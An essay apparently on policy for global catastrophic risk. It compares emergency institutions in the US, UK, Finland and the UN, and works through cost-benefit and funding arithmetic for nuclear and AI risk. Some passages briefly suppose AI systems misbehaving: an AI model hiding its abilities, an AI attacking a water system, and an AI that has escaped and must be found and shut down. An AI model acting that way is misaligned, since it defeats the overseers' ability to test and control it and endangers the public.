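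FEMA is probably less prepared for a catastrophe than it was in 2024, because it lacks a strategic plan and enough experienced people. In theory, these changes could help it prepare for global catastrophes, since it could spend less time on ordinary floods and more on nuclear winter, and stronger states would be useful if Washington were destroyed. But FEMA staff learn to run large relief operations in ordinary disasters, and the 2022 act requires planners to assume that state governments may have stopped working.

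### Britain, Finland and the United Nations

The United Kingdom has published a National Risk Register since 2008. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and it describes a reasonable worst case for each danger so that planners know what they would have to cope with. The register and the government's Resilience Action Plan set out a process for updating the assessment, according to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025).

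The Cabinet Office coordinates this work, but each risk has a lead department. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, local services must assess risks and plan for them, and ministers can issue temporary regulations in an emergency. Specialists on advanced AI work at the AI Security Institute. Dividing the work this way keeps expertise close to each problem, but a department may neglect a disaster whose worst effects would fall on other departments.

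Finland plans more explicitly by function. Its national security strategy lists vital functions that society must maintain in all conditions, including leadership, the economy and supplies, and the population's ability to cope. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency stores fuel and at least six months' worth of grain, and works with companies to keep essential goods moving. The country has shelter space for about 4.8 million people, most of its population, largely because the law requires owners of large buildings to provide it.

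Finland built this system because it feared war with a much larger neighbor, but many of its preparations would also help if a cyberattack cut off imports or a nuclear war elsewhere ruined a harvest. Six months of grain would not last through a nuclear winter, but it would give the government time to find other ways to feed people.

No country can keep world trade going alone. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a severe global shock. It would not be a permanent organization. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments supported a stronger UN response to such shocks. They gave the secretary-general no new powers over countries, so he could use the platform to press them to keep exporting grain but could not order them to do so.

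| Institution | Authority | Money |
|---|---|---|
| US act of 2022 | Officials can coordinate assessments, plans and reports | None of its own |
| FEMA | Coordinates federal relief, mainly after the president declares a disaster | Congress sets its budget and disaster fund |
| UK Cabinet Office | Coordinates departments, while ministers hold emergency powers | Departments mostly pay to prepare for their own risks |
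| Finland's supply agency | Holds reserves and organizes preparation with companies | A fund long supported by a levy on energy |
| Proposed UN platform | Can bring governments together but not command them | None of its own |

Finland's arrangement looks best suited to rare disasters, because its agency owns supplies and does not depend entirely on each year's budget. The arrangement may be hard to copy in a country whose citizens don't feel threatened.

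### The cost-benefit case for spending more

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the cost-benefit analysis agencies use to judge road safety rules already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Advocates of such spending often appeal to longtermism, the view that improving humanity's long-term future is especially important, but this argument doesn't require it.

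They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An average American would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

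Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccines, monitoring for new viruses, AI safety research and taking American land-based missiles off high alert. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at at least $7 million, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. If the benefit is counted only at the end of the decade and discounted at 7% a year, it falls to $646 billion.

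The package passes the test even with these cautious figures. The benefits would be over 20 times the costs if the package lowered the risk by 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, and if they used the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate.

The reduction in risk is the least certain number, and it is a judgment. Counting every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe also depends on severe estimates of famine, which rest on the disputed smoke models. But assuming everyone faces an equal risk probably understates American deaths in a nuclear war with Russia.

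The package as a whole also provides little information about nuclear and AI measures, because Shulman and Thornley allocate at most $10 billion to each and nearly all the rest to preventing pandemics. But by their most cautious method, spending $20 billion on nuclear and AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 3 in 100,000 over the decade.

Most of the package is prevention, so this is not directly an argument for all-hazards institutions. The following estimate applies the same method to them, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next decade, and a better national plan would save one American in a hundred if it happened. The plan would save 33,000 lives on average, worth about $117 billion after the same discount. If it cost $5 billion, it would be an excellent investment, provided it led to real stockpiles and exercises.

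Shulman and Thornley see two advantages in leaving longtermism mostly out of the argument. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject such cuts. Policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require much smaller sacrifices and, they argue, would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They still support government spending on measures such as refuges to help rebuild civilization, if citizens were willing to fund them.

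The argument also supports cooperation between countries. Under the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion program that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country gained, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Measuring a country's ability to cope

A government that spends more will want to know whether the country is becoming more resilient. For AI, Gandhi and colleagues propose measuring three things. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources for immediate response, such as medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term changes, such as training cybersecurity staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

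A trial of the method on Australia, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, identified some specific gaps, including in stockpiles and in screening purchases of dangerous materials. It produced no overall score because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Useful data on cybersecurity were also hard to find.

Some of the suggested measures are rough. The number of users of GitHub, a code-sharing site for programmers, could stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but many programmers know little about security. For biological risks, the Australian trial used the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then suffered heavily from Covid-19. Scores based on plans and laboratories may not reflect whether leaders will act and whether the public will trust them.

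Exercises would probably be a better test. Officials could cut a region off from outside networks for a day and record how long hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries kept working. This would measure those services directly, although a day is too short to reveal some shortages.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments may be more willing to pay for resilience if it also helps them compete. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that it does. In Jackson's view, connecting AI agents to complicated systems will make some accidents inevitable, so countries should compare the benefits of AI that remain after paying for the damage.

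Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. A rival starts two years later, gains $90 billion a year and loses only $10 billion. The first country is $120 billion ahead when the rival starts, but its lead shrinks by $20 billion a year and disappears after six more years. These numbers are invented, and Jackson's argument also rests on hypothetical scenarios, not on a record of countries gaining an advantage this way.

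Jackson suggests that countries borrow from civil defense and from the preparations for terrorism made after September 11, involving individuals, companies and local governments. This could reduce the race to deploy unsafe systems if leaders came to believe that avoiding damage mattered more than being first. It could also intensify the race if they decided that a resilient country could take more risks.

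Most of the accidents Jackson considers are much smaller than a national catastrophe. A company that can restore deleted files quickly may not be ready for a month without electricity. Frequent small accidents would still give governments a reason to keep trained staff and working backups, which they might otherwise not maintain.

### Can a general agency do the job?

Critics doubt that a general emergency agency could understand nuclear weapons or advanced AI. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, supports this concern by listing a lack of technical expertise, slow reactions and failures of imagination among the common weaknesses of public administrations.

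An agency like FEMA can help after a catastrophe without understanding how it happened. If an AI attacked the water system, for example, FEMA could still deliver bottled water. But the critics are right that such an agency is poorly suited to prevention, because it can't find an error in missile-warning software or tell whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. The measures RAND lists for preventing nuclear war also have almost nothing in common with those it lists for preventing AI catastrophes.

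Another worry is that such agencies drift towards floods and storms, which happen every year and get voters' attention. American national exercises give mixed evidence of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*, the government simulated terrorism in 2016, a hurricane in 2018 and an earthquake in 2022. The 2020 exercise was about cybersecurity, but FEMA canceled most of it because its staff were busy with Covid-19.

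Earthquake exercises prepare people for lost power and communications, but after an earthquake, help can usually come from undamaged regions. An exercise for a global catastrophe should rule out outside help, as the 2022 act requires, and continue long enough for supplies to run short.

Agencies may also lose funding after quiet years, when preparation looks wasteful. FEMA's recent cuts, however, came after disasters had become more frequent and complex, and resulted from a dispute over the size of government and who should pay for ordinary disasters. Combining catastrophe planning with routine aid can therefore expose the planning to unrelated political fights. But the government also cut specialist nuclear offices in 2025, so keeping catastrophe planning in a separate office doesn't guarantee its funding either. A dedicated fund like Finland's, together with minimum stocks set by law, would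 give some protection.

### What to share and what to keep separate

The division below is a judgment about which work a general agency could do for both risks.

| Function | General agency | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water and medicine | Store and deliver them | Advise on fallout, contamination or disease |
| Power and communications | Set priorities and organize backups | Repair grids and keep attackers out |
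| Continuity of government | Maintain succession plans and alternative sites | Protect nuclear command and verify orders |
| Public warnings | Run the channels and rehearse their use | Decide what people should do |
| Preventing nuclear war | Very little | Warning systems, launch procedures and diplomacy |
| Preventing AI catastrophes | Very little | Model testing, security and limits on dangerous systems |
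| Stopping an AI that has escaped | Keep people alive during a shutdown | Find the system and decide what to switch off |

One agency can run the sirens and broadcasts for both nuclear and AI catastrophes, but it needs separate advice for each because the wrong advice could kill people. People near the fallout from a nuclear explosion should usually stay indoors, whereas people might need to go out and collect supplies during a shutdown to contain an AI.

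A sensible arrangement would give a small central office the power to demand plans from every department and a budget for supplies that no single department would buy. Nuclear and AI specialists would stay in their own agencies but join the central office's exercises. The office should report to somebody who can overrule departments, such as the prime minister or the president's national security adviser, because without that authority behind it, it may do little more than write reports.

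## Counting the benefits without counting them twice

Suppose a central office asks its nuclear and AI specialists what a new round of US-China talks would achieve, and each group replies that the talks would lower the risk it studies by half a percentage point. The total benefit could be about one point if the groups have different disasters in mind, or only half a point if both are thinking of the same war. The office can't tell which without looking at the scenarios behind the estimates.

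Except where a source is named, the numbers below are invented.

### Two separate risks

The easiest case is two independent catastrophes, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. If p_N is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over some period and p_A the chance of an AI catastrophe, the chance of avoiding both is

S = (1 − p_N)(1 − p_A)

An intervention that lowers the nuclear risk by d_N and the AI risk by d_A raises S by

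d_N(1 − p_A) + d_A(1 − p_N) + d_N·d_A

The first term is smaller than d_N because preventing a nuclear catastrophe doesn't keep the world safe if an AI catastrophe happens anyway. The second term makes the same correction for AI. The third covers the rare case in which both catastrophes would have happened and the intervention prevents both.

If nuclear risk is 2%, AI risk is 10%, and an intervention reduces them by 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, the three terms are 0.18, 0.49 and 0.001 points. The total gain is 0.671 points, while adding the two reductions gives 0.7.

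That error of about 4% is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the risks themselves. Shulman and Thornley used estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who warned that his figures were meant only "to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

### One war in two accounts

Shared pathways cause a much larger error. Suppose nuclear risk is 5% and AI risk is 10%, but one percentage point of each is the same event, a nuclear war that starts with an AI error. If at most one catastrophe can happen in the period, separate risks add up, and the total is 5 + 10 − 1 = 14%.

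Better testing of missile-warning software might halve the shared pathway, which would lower the total risk by 0.5 points. A nuclear analyst and an AI analyst would each correctly report a fall of 0.5 points, and adding their reports would give a full point. The correct sum is

total benefit = nuclear benefit + AI benefit − benefit on the shared pathway

The size of the error depends on the intervention. If talks lowered purely nuclear risk by 0.2 points, purely AI risk by 0.2 and risk from the shared pathway by 0.1, each analyst would count the shared 0.1 and report 0.3. The two figures would add up to 0.6, only 20% above the true total of 0.5.

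Estimates of the risk from underlying causes, such as rivalry between states, can also lead to double counting. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord thinks that great power war effectively adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century. Much of that added risk presumably comes from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and carelessly deployed AI. Adding it to separate estimates for those dangers would count many of the same disasters twice.

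### Costs left out or charged twice

These mistakes can change which projects get funded. NunoSempere (2026) estimates in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million (range: about $1.5 million to $13 million) to lower existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The estimate comes from comparing the money available for this work with the total risk.

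Suppose a nuclear funder and an AI funder each pay $200 million for a program that lowers existential risk by half a percentage point.

| How the funders count | Basis points | Cost | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50 | $400 million | $8 million |
| The benefit goes into both causes' accounts | 100 | $400 million | $4 million |
| One funder claims the whole benefit but lists only its own payment | 50 | $200 million | $4 million |
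| Both causes' accounts list the full cost | 50 | $800 million | $16 million |

The program doesn't meet the $5.4 million threshold, but two of the three mistakes make it look as if it does.

*Shapley values* (2019), an essay on dividing credit, has a similar example with four parties. A charity, a charity evaluator, a philosopher who publicizes the charity and a donor each spend $5,000, and all four are necessary to save a life. Each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another one the same way would cost $20,000.

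An intervention that reduces one risk can increase another. If a missile inspector leaves to work on data centers, for example, an AI analyst may record better verification while nobody records the loss to nuclear arms control. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, avoid this omission by dividing the change in the total probability of a global catastrophe by the cost. Their most dramatic example of a trade-off is the launch of a superintelligent AI, which could cause a catastrophe if the AI's goals were unsafe or prevent several others if they were safe.

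### Dividing the credit between two funders

Funders usually measure their credit by asking what would have happened without them. In an example from *Shapley values*, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund one project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project needs both donations, so each donor claims all 15 units, and the claims add up to 30. Donors who want the most credit would therefore choose the joint project, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total.

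The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the real total. Each participant's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. Here a donor adds nothing by joining first and 15 by joining second, so each gets 7.5. Since 7.5 is less than 10, donors who compare Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

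The shares can be unequal. Suppose a nuclear funder could run a small dialogue alone, worth 2 units, while an AI funder has no contacts and could achieve nothing alone. Together they could run a dialogue worth 6 units.

| | Nuclear funder | AI funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the nuclear funder joins first | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Added if the AI funder joins first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
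| What would be lost without this funder | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The credit claimed can also add up to less than the total benefit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't. The usual method therefore gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. A shared intervention could easily go uncredited in the same way, because it appeals to two groups of funders and either might have paid for all of it.

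Shapley values are better for dividing credit afterwards than for guiding every funding decision. If one donor has already paid $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back, the other donor adds 15 units by joining but only 10 by funding something else. Joining is the better choice, even though the second donor's Shapley value for it is still 7.5. Donors who haven't committed yet would do best to plan together, as if they had a single budget.

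Exact Shapley values are also impractical for large efforts. Ten participants can form 1,024 combinations, and somebody would have to estimate the result of each. NunoSempere considers this impossible for existential risk and suggests reducing each claim in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needed. In the dialogue example, halving the claims of 6 and 4 gives 3 and 2, close to the correct shares.

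### Measures that block the same disaster

Two interventions can overlap even within a single cause. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three steps. If c is the chance that a danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, the probability of extinction is

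p = c·g·e

A false alarm could start a nuclear war that leads to nuclear winter. De-alerting might halve the chance of the war, a hotline might halve the chance that it spreads, and resilient foods might halve the chance that nobody survives. Each measure alone would remove 50% of the extinction risk. Adding the three figures gives an impossible 150%. Together the measures would remove 87.5%, because each halves only the risk that the others leave.

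Even that figure holds only if the measures fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed together, the risk would still be 10%, and nine of them would add nothing. Two AI warning systems trained on the same simulations could also fail together.

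Measures can also make each other more effective. A hotline message that takes 20 minutes to write is useless to a president who has ten minutes to decide, but it could prevent a war if another measure ensures that missiles take hours to launch. An estimate has to cover the whole package, because adding up the measures' separate effects may overstate or understate their combined effect.

Costs interact as well. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. A country might reasonably give up 30% of its income to avert any one of four disasters, but it can't give up 120% to avert all four.

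### Deaths and existential risk

Benefits can't be added together if they are measured in different units. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, and one such war in 50 leads to a permanent collapse of civilization. Resilient foods would halve both the deaths and the chance of permanent collapse. A separate project would lower the chance of losing control of AI by 0.05 percentage points, where losing control means that people stay alive but permanently lose their influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could still be materially prosperous after such a loss.

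| Project | Chance of a global catastrophe | Deaths avoided, on average | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods | No change | 10 million | 0.01 points lower |
| Preventing loss of control | 0.05 points lower | None | 0.05 points lower |

The AI project would seem to have no value if we counted only deaths, as would the food if we counted only the chance of a catastrophe. Reporting these columns separately is safest, because combining them requires an ethical judgment about how many lives the loss of humanity's future is worth.

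*Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on Ord's work, explains that existential risks are easier to compare with each other because comparing their probabilities is usually enough. Human extinction and permanent collapse differ in how bad they are, but both are far worse than a future in which humanity fulfills its potential, so the difference between them usually matters little. One exception is a catastrophe that also creates suffering on an astronomical scale.

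The existential part of nuclear risk is easy to misclassify. A comment on the forum post *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of it is indirect. For example, a war might disrupt international cooperation or release biological weapons while weakening the defenses against them. An analyst could count an extinction caused by those weapons under nuclear war or under biological weapons, but should not count it under both.

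### How people divide a budget

Even with correct estimates, people may spend the money badly. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide a budget between several independent existential risks. One existential catastrophe is enough to ruin the future, so the aim is to maximize the chance of surviving all of them, which is the product

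(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk without new spending, a is how much the whole budget would add to that chance, and v is the share of the budget that the risk receives. Elga and colleagues prove that the best division depends on the ratio s/a, the survival chance divided by how much the budget would add to it. Spending on a risk raises its survival chance and therefore its ratio. The money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio matches the next lowest, and then to both risks.

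For example, suppose a budget of $100 million can be split between two disasters. The chance of surviving the first is 40%, and the whole budget would add 50 percentage points, for a ratio of 40/50 = 0.8. The chance of surviving the second is 48%, and the whole budget would add 40 points, for a ratio of 48/40 = 1.2. The best split is $70 million for the first and $30 million for the second, which raises the chances to 75% and 60% and both ratios to 1.5. The chance of surviving both disasters is then 75% × 60% = 45%, compared with 44.2% for an even split.

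Money should go where it has more effect and, other things being equal, to the risk people are less likely to survive. In the paper's example, the chance of surviving one catastrophe is 4% and the chance of surviving the other is 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

In the experiments, American adults played the director of an organization that works to reduce existential risk. They divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120. The results cover the 2,072 people who passed an attention check, 783 in the first experiment and 1,289 in the second.

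People in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks that responded well to spending, as they should have, but paid too little attention to low survival chances. The researchers fitted a simple model to these choices and to the best possible ones. Survival chances had a weight of 0.97 in people's choices and 3.63 in the best ones. The weights for responsiveness to spending were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

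The second experiment presented the same problems in two other ways. One group read how much the spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Neither version led to better choices, and 59% of those who saw the factors failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. This would also work well for shared interventions, because nobody would have to add up the benefits claimed under separate causes. The study's participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. In the problems they were given, the last dollar spent on a risk did as much good as the first, which is rarely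 true.

### When the survival chances hardly matter

Many of the experiment's problems used survival chances far lower than most estimates of nuclear and AI risk imply, some as low as 1%. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed with a commenter, Vasco Grilo, that the effect is modest when risks are low. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the lower one does 10% more good than an equal improvement to the higher one. If the lower chance is 80%, it does about 24% more good. According to Elga, Ord also notes in an appendix on combined risks in his book *The Precipice* that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

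With the 2% nuclear risk and 10% AI risk used earlier, a small cut in AI risk would be worth about 9% more than an equal cut in nuclear risk. Most funders can ignore this difference, because they don't know to within 9% how much a project lowers either risk.

The effect becomes very large when one risk is very high. With a nuclear risk of 10% and an AI risk of 90%, the total would be 91%. Eliminating the nuclear risk alone would lower the total by one percentage point, while eliminating the AI risk alone would lower it by 81. Anyone that pessimistic about AI should use the full formula.

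### Whether to separate the causes at all

*Existential Risk is a single category*, another forum post, argues that dividing existential risk by cause is a mistake, because its definition mentions only outcomes. In the post's example, a nuclear war partly collapses civilization, and an extremist group later ends the world with an engineered virus. Neither nuclear weapons nor bioterrorism is clearly the cause of the catastrophe, and the post argues that it doesn't matter which one is. It considers it more useful to ask how much each factor contributes to existential risk of any kind.

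This approach also accounts for side effects. A climate policy could lower the risk from climate change but raise total risk by slowing economic growth, and someone who looked only at climate risk would miss the increase.

The argument is right about the final sum but doesn't help much with the estimates that go into it. One commenter replied that science works by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to reason about. To judge how far a fail-safe review would lower the total risk, somebody has to know how warning software fails and what officers do when it does, and a specialist in engineered viruses would be little help with that.

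Separate accounts for nuclear and AI risk are therefore still useful for studying how disasters happen and deciding who should prevent them. A funder whose donors gave money for nuclear work also needs to show what it did about nuclear risk. But a fall in one account may not lower the total by the same amount. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one path to catastrophe is weak evidence of lower overall risk until someone has checked the alternatives. A rule that kept AI out of missile warning, for example, might achieve little if the same software wrote the president's intelligence briefing.

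### A procedure for adding up the benefits

Baum and Barrett recommend asking which sets of actions would lower the total risk, and by how much. The steps below are one way to answer that question for nuclear and AI risk.

1. Choose one period and one level of harm for all the estimates. A yearly nuclear risk can't be added to an AI risk for the whole century.
2. List scenarios that don't overlap. A nuclear war that would not have happened without AI gets its own line, and so does a chain of disasters such as a war followed by an engineered virus.
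3. Estimate how the whole package would change each scenario, including any that it makes more likely.
4. Add up the changes once, and compare the result with everything that all the funders would spend.

Suppose a package combines US-China talks with better testing of missile-warning software, but takes some engineers away from research on loss of control.

| Scenario | Risk before | Risk after | Change, in points |
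|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 4.0% | 3.8% | −0.2 |
| Nuclear war that starts with an AI error | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| AI misuse or failure without nuclear weapons | 3.0% | 2.9% | −0.1 |
| Loss of control without nuclear weapons | 6.0% | 6.1% | +0.1 |
| Total | 14.0% | 13.3% | −0.7 |

Nuclear specialists would report a benefit of 0.7 points and AI specialists a benefit of 0.5, so adding their reports would give 1.2 points when the correct total is 0.7. The correct total alone does not show whether the package is a better use of the money than specialized work.

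Most of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of nuclear wars that start with an AI error, and nobody has good data on how likely those are. If that risk were 0.2% instead of 1% and the package still halved it, the total benefit would be 0.3 percentage points. An honest estimate would show the total for both values.

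## Whether serving both causes is a reason for priority

A project can lower both nuclear and AI risk and still be a worse use of money than one that lowers a single risk by much more. Helping with both is a reason to fund a project first only if the combined benefit is greater than the benefit of spending the same money elsewhere.

### The case for funding shared work first

The simplest argument is that one grant can bring two benefits. A nuclear funder who supports talks between American and Chinese experts might count only the lower chance of war, and an AI funder only the better chance of an agreement on dangerous models. If each weighs only one benefit against the full cost, both may turn down a project that is worth funding. This may be one reason such talks get so little money. According to Founders Pledge, unofficial diplomacy programs that involve the United States receive only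 $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropists. Founders Pledge runs a single program that covers these talks, confidence-building on military AI, and nuclear risk reduction.

Another argument is that shared work is useful whichever risk turns out to be larger. Suppose a specialized project produces 7 units of benefit if its funder has picked the larger risk and nothing otherwise, while a shared project produces 4 units either way. (These numbers, and any below without a source, are invented.) A funder who is 50% confident of having picked the larger risk should expect 3.5 units from the specialized project and choose the shared one. At 60% confidence, the specialized project's expected benefit is 4.2 units, so the funder should choose it instead.

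This argument is good for people who are close to undecided between the two causes, but it weakens quickly as they come to favor one. A cautious funder could also get a guaranteed 3.5 units by splitting the money equally between nuclear and AI specialists. The shared project is better in this example only because it produces 4 units, since splitting the money is just as safe.

Shared projects may also attract wider political support. If 30 members of a 100-seat legislature care most about nuclear war and another 30 about AI, a bill that addresses both could pass when two separate bills would fail. But a combined bill can also unite opponents. One that paired missile limits with data center inspections would give both defense hawks and technology companies a reason to oppose it. Grain reserves and backup power are better suited to a coalition because few people object to them except on cost.

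### Suspicious convergence

The claim that one project is the best available for both risks is much bolder. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of helping others, call this suspicious convergence. In a well-known example, an opera lover argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend replies that she cares about human welfare, he says the opera is the best way to promote that too.

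The best candidate by one measure is rarely the best by another, even when the two measures usually go together. Fast runners tend to be good at throwing, but a champion sprinter is very unlikely to be a champion discus thrower, because the two events require different training and someone among the many people who run nearly as fast will throw further. If 50 projects had unrelated rankings for nuclear and AI risk, there would be a 2% chance that the same project topped both. The chance is higher if the rankings are positively related, if there are few projects, or if one project is far ahead of the rest.

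One check for bias is whether a new reason has changed anyone's plans. Suppose an organization has spent years preparing to feed people in a nuclear winter, then concludes that its work is also the best preparation for AI catastrophes. If it keeps working only on greenhouses and food factories, which would help little in a short blackout, it has probably found another argument for its old plan without looking for the best AI project.

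A biased person can still be right, and it is not surprising for a project to help reduce both risks without being the best way to reduce either. Such a project is often enough to make cooperation between funders worthwhile.

### Two rules for choosing

Let b_N and b_A be the nuclear and AI benefits of a dollar spent on a shared project. Let B_N be the nuclear benefit of a dollar spent on the best specialized nuclear project, and B_A the AI benefit of a dollar spent on the best specialized AI project. All four are in the same unit, such as reduction in existential risk.

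A funder who cares about both risks should choose the shared project only if

b_N + b_A > the larger of B_N and B_A

The sum should count any benefit through a shared pathway only once. If a specialized project also helps with the other risk, that benefit belongs on the right-hand side.

Suppose b_N = 1.5, b_A = 3, B_N = 2 and B_A = 10. The shared project produces 4.5 units per dollar and the best AI project produces 10, so this funder should choose the AI project. If the best AI projects already had all the money they could use, and the next one produced only 4 units per dollar, the shared project would be the better choice.

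The answer is different for two funders who each care about only one risk. Suppose the nuclear funder pays a share x of the shared project's cost and the AI funder pays the rest. The nuclear funder gains if b_N > x·B_N, so it will pay at most b_N/B_N, which is 75% here. The AI funder will pay at most b_A/B_A, or 30%. Both can gain if these shares add up to more than the full cost:

b_N/B_N + b_A/B_A > 1

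Here the sum is 1.05, so a deal is possible, but only if the nuclear funder pays between 70% and 75% of the cost. The table shows a $100 million project split 72% to 28%.

| Funder | Pays | Its benefit from the shared project | Its benefit from spending the same money on its own best project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $72 million | 150 | 144 |
| AI | $28 million | 300 | 280 |

Each funder does better than it would alone, although the full $100 million would produce 1,000 units if spent on the best AI project. The deal makes sense only because the nuclear funder would not spend its $72 million on AI. Many real funders are similarly restricted because donors gave them money for one purpose. A foundation that is free to choose should not use the second rule to justify ignoring the first.

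The gains are also small, 4% for the nuclear funder and 7% for the AI funder, and months of negotiation could use them up. If the AI benefit of the shared project were 2.4 instead of 3, the sum would be 0.99 and no split would satisfy both funders. Each funder also has a reason to understate how much it wants the project, so that the other pays more.

Funders do cooperate on nuclear risk. Carnegie Corporation describes a consortium that includes Founders Pledge and Longview. But its members all want to reduce nuclear risk, so we can infer little from it about how easily a nuclear funder and an AI funder could agree on a price.

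### Resilient foods against AI safety

The first rule requires estimates of the benefits, which nobody has published for most shared interventions. ALLFED's work is an exception. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared research and planning for resilient foods with AI safety research. They gave a range for each uncertain input, drew values from those ranges 32,000 times, and each time calculated how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would save.

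They made two versions. One combines the lead researcher's estimates with a survey of people who study global catastrophes, and the other uses co-author Anders Sandberg's estimates. The table gives the average values of the main nuclear inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US-Russia nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
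| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four averages gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In the survey version, 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30% is about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's inputs give about 0.5%. He expected a nuclear war to do a sixth as much lasting damage, but he also expected the preparation to stay useful almost four times as long, which offsets much of the difference. Both versions also include smaller shocks that cut the world's food production by about 10%.

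The AI half of the model starts with a risk of a little over 5% that AI destroys humanity's potential, based on a rough average of its inputs. About 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each additional researcher costs $6 million over a career and eventually brings in others. The model then calculates the value of one more dollar after the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety.

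In a similar paper in 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a loss of electricity and industry. The preparation would cost about $30 million in one version and $50 million in Sandberg's. It would consist of instructions, government plans and a shortwave radio network with 4,000 receivers, enough to put 80% of the world's people within a day's walk of one. Some of the estimates came from an audience poll at an effective altruism conference, where people thought on average that this preparation would prevent 40% of the lasting damage from a global loss of industry. Sandberg's estimate was 3%.

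The next table converts the published results into dollars per basis point (0.01% of humanity's long-term potential). The ranges cover the middle 90% of the results. The last column gives each model's estimate of the chance that resilience is more cost-effective than AI safety, first for the last dollar of the full budget and then for the next dollar at the time of publication.

| Model | Resilience, average cost per basis point | AI safety, cost per basis point | Chance that resilience is better |
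|---|---|---|---|
| Foods, survey | $50,000 to $50 million | $10 million to $5 billion | 84%, then 98% |
| Foods, Sandberg | $125,000 to $3.3 million | $10 million to $5 billion | 93%, then 99% |
| Loss of industry, poll | $33,000 to $250 million | $20 million to $12.5 billion | 88%, then over 99% |
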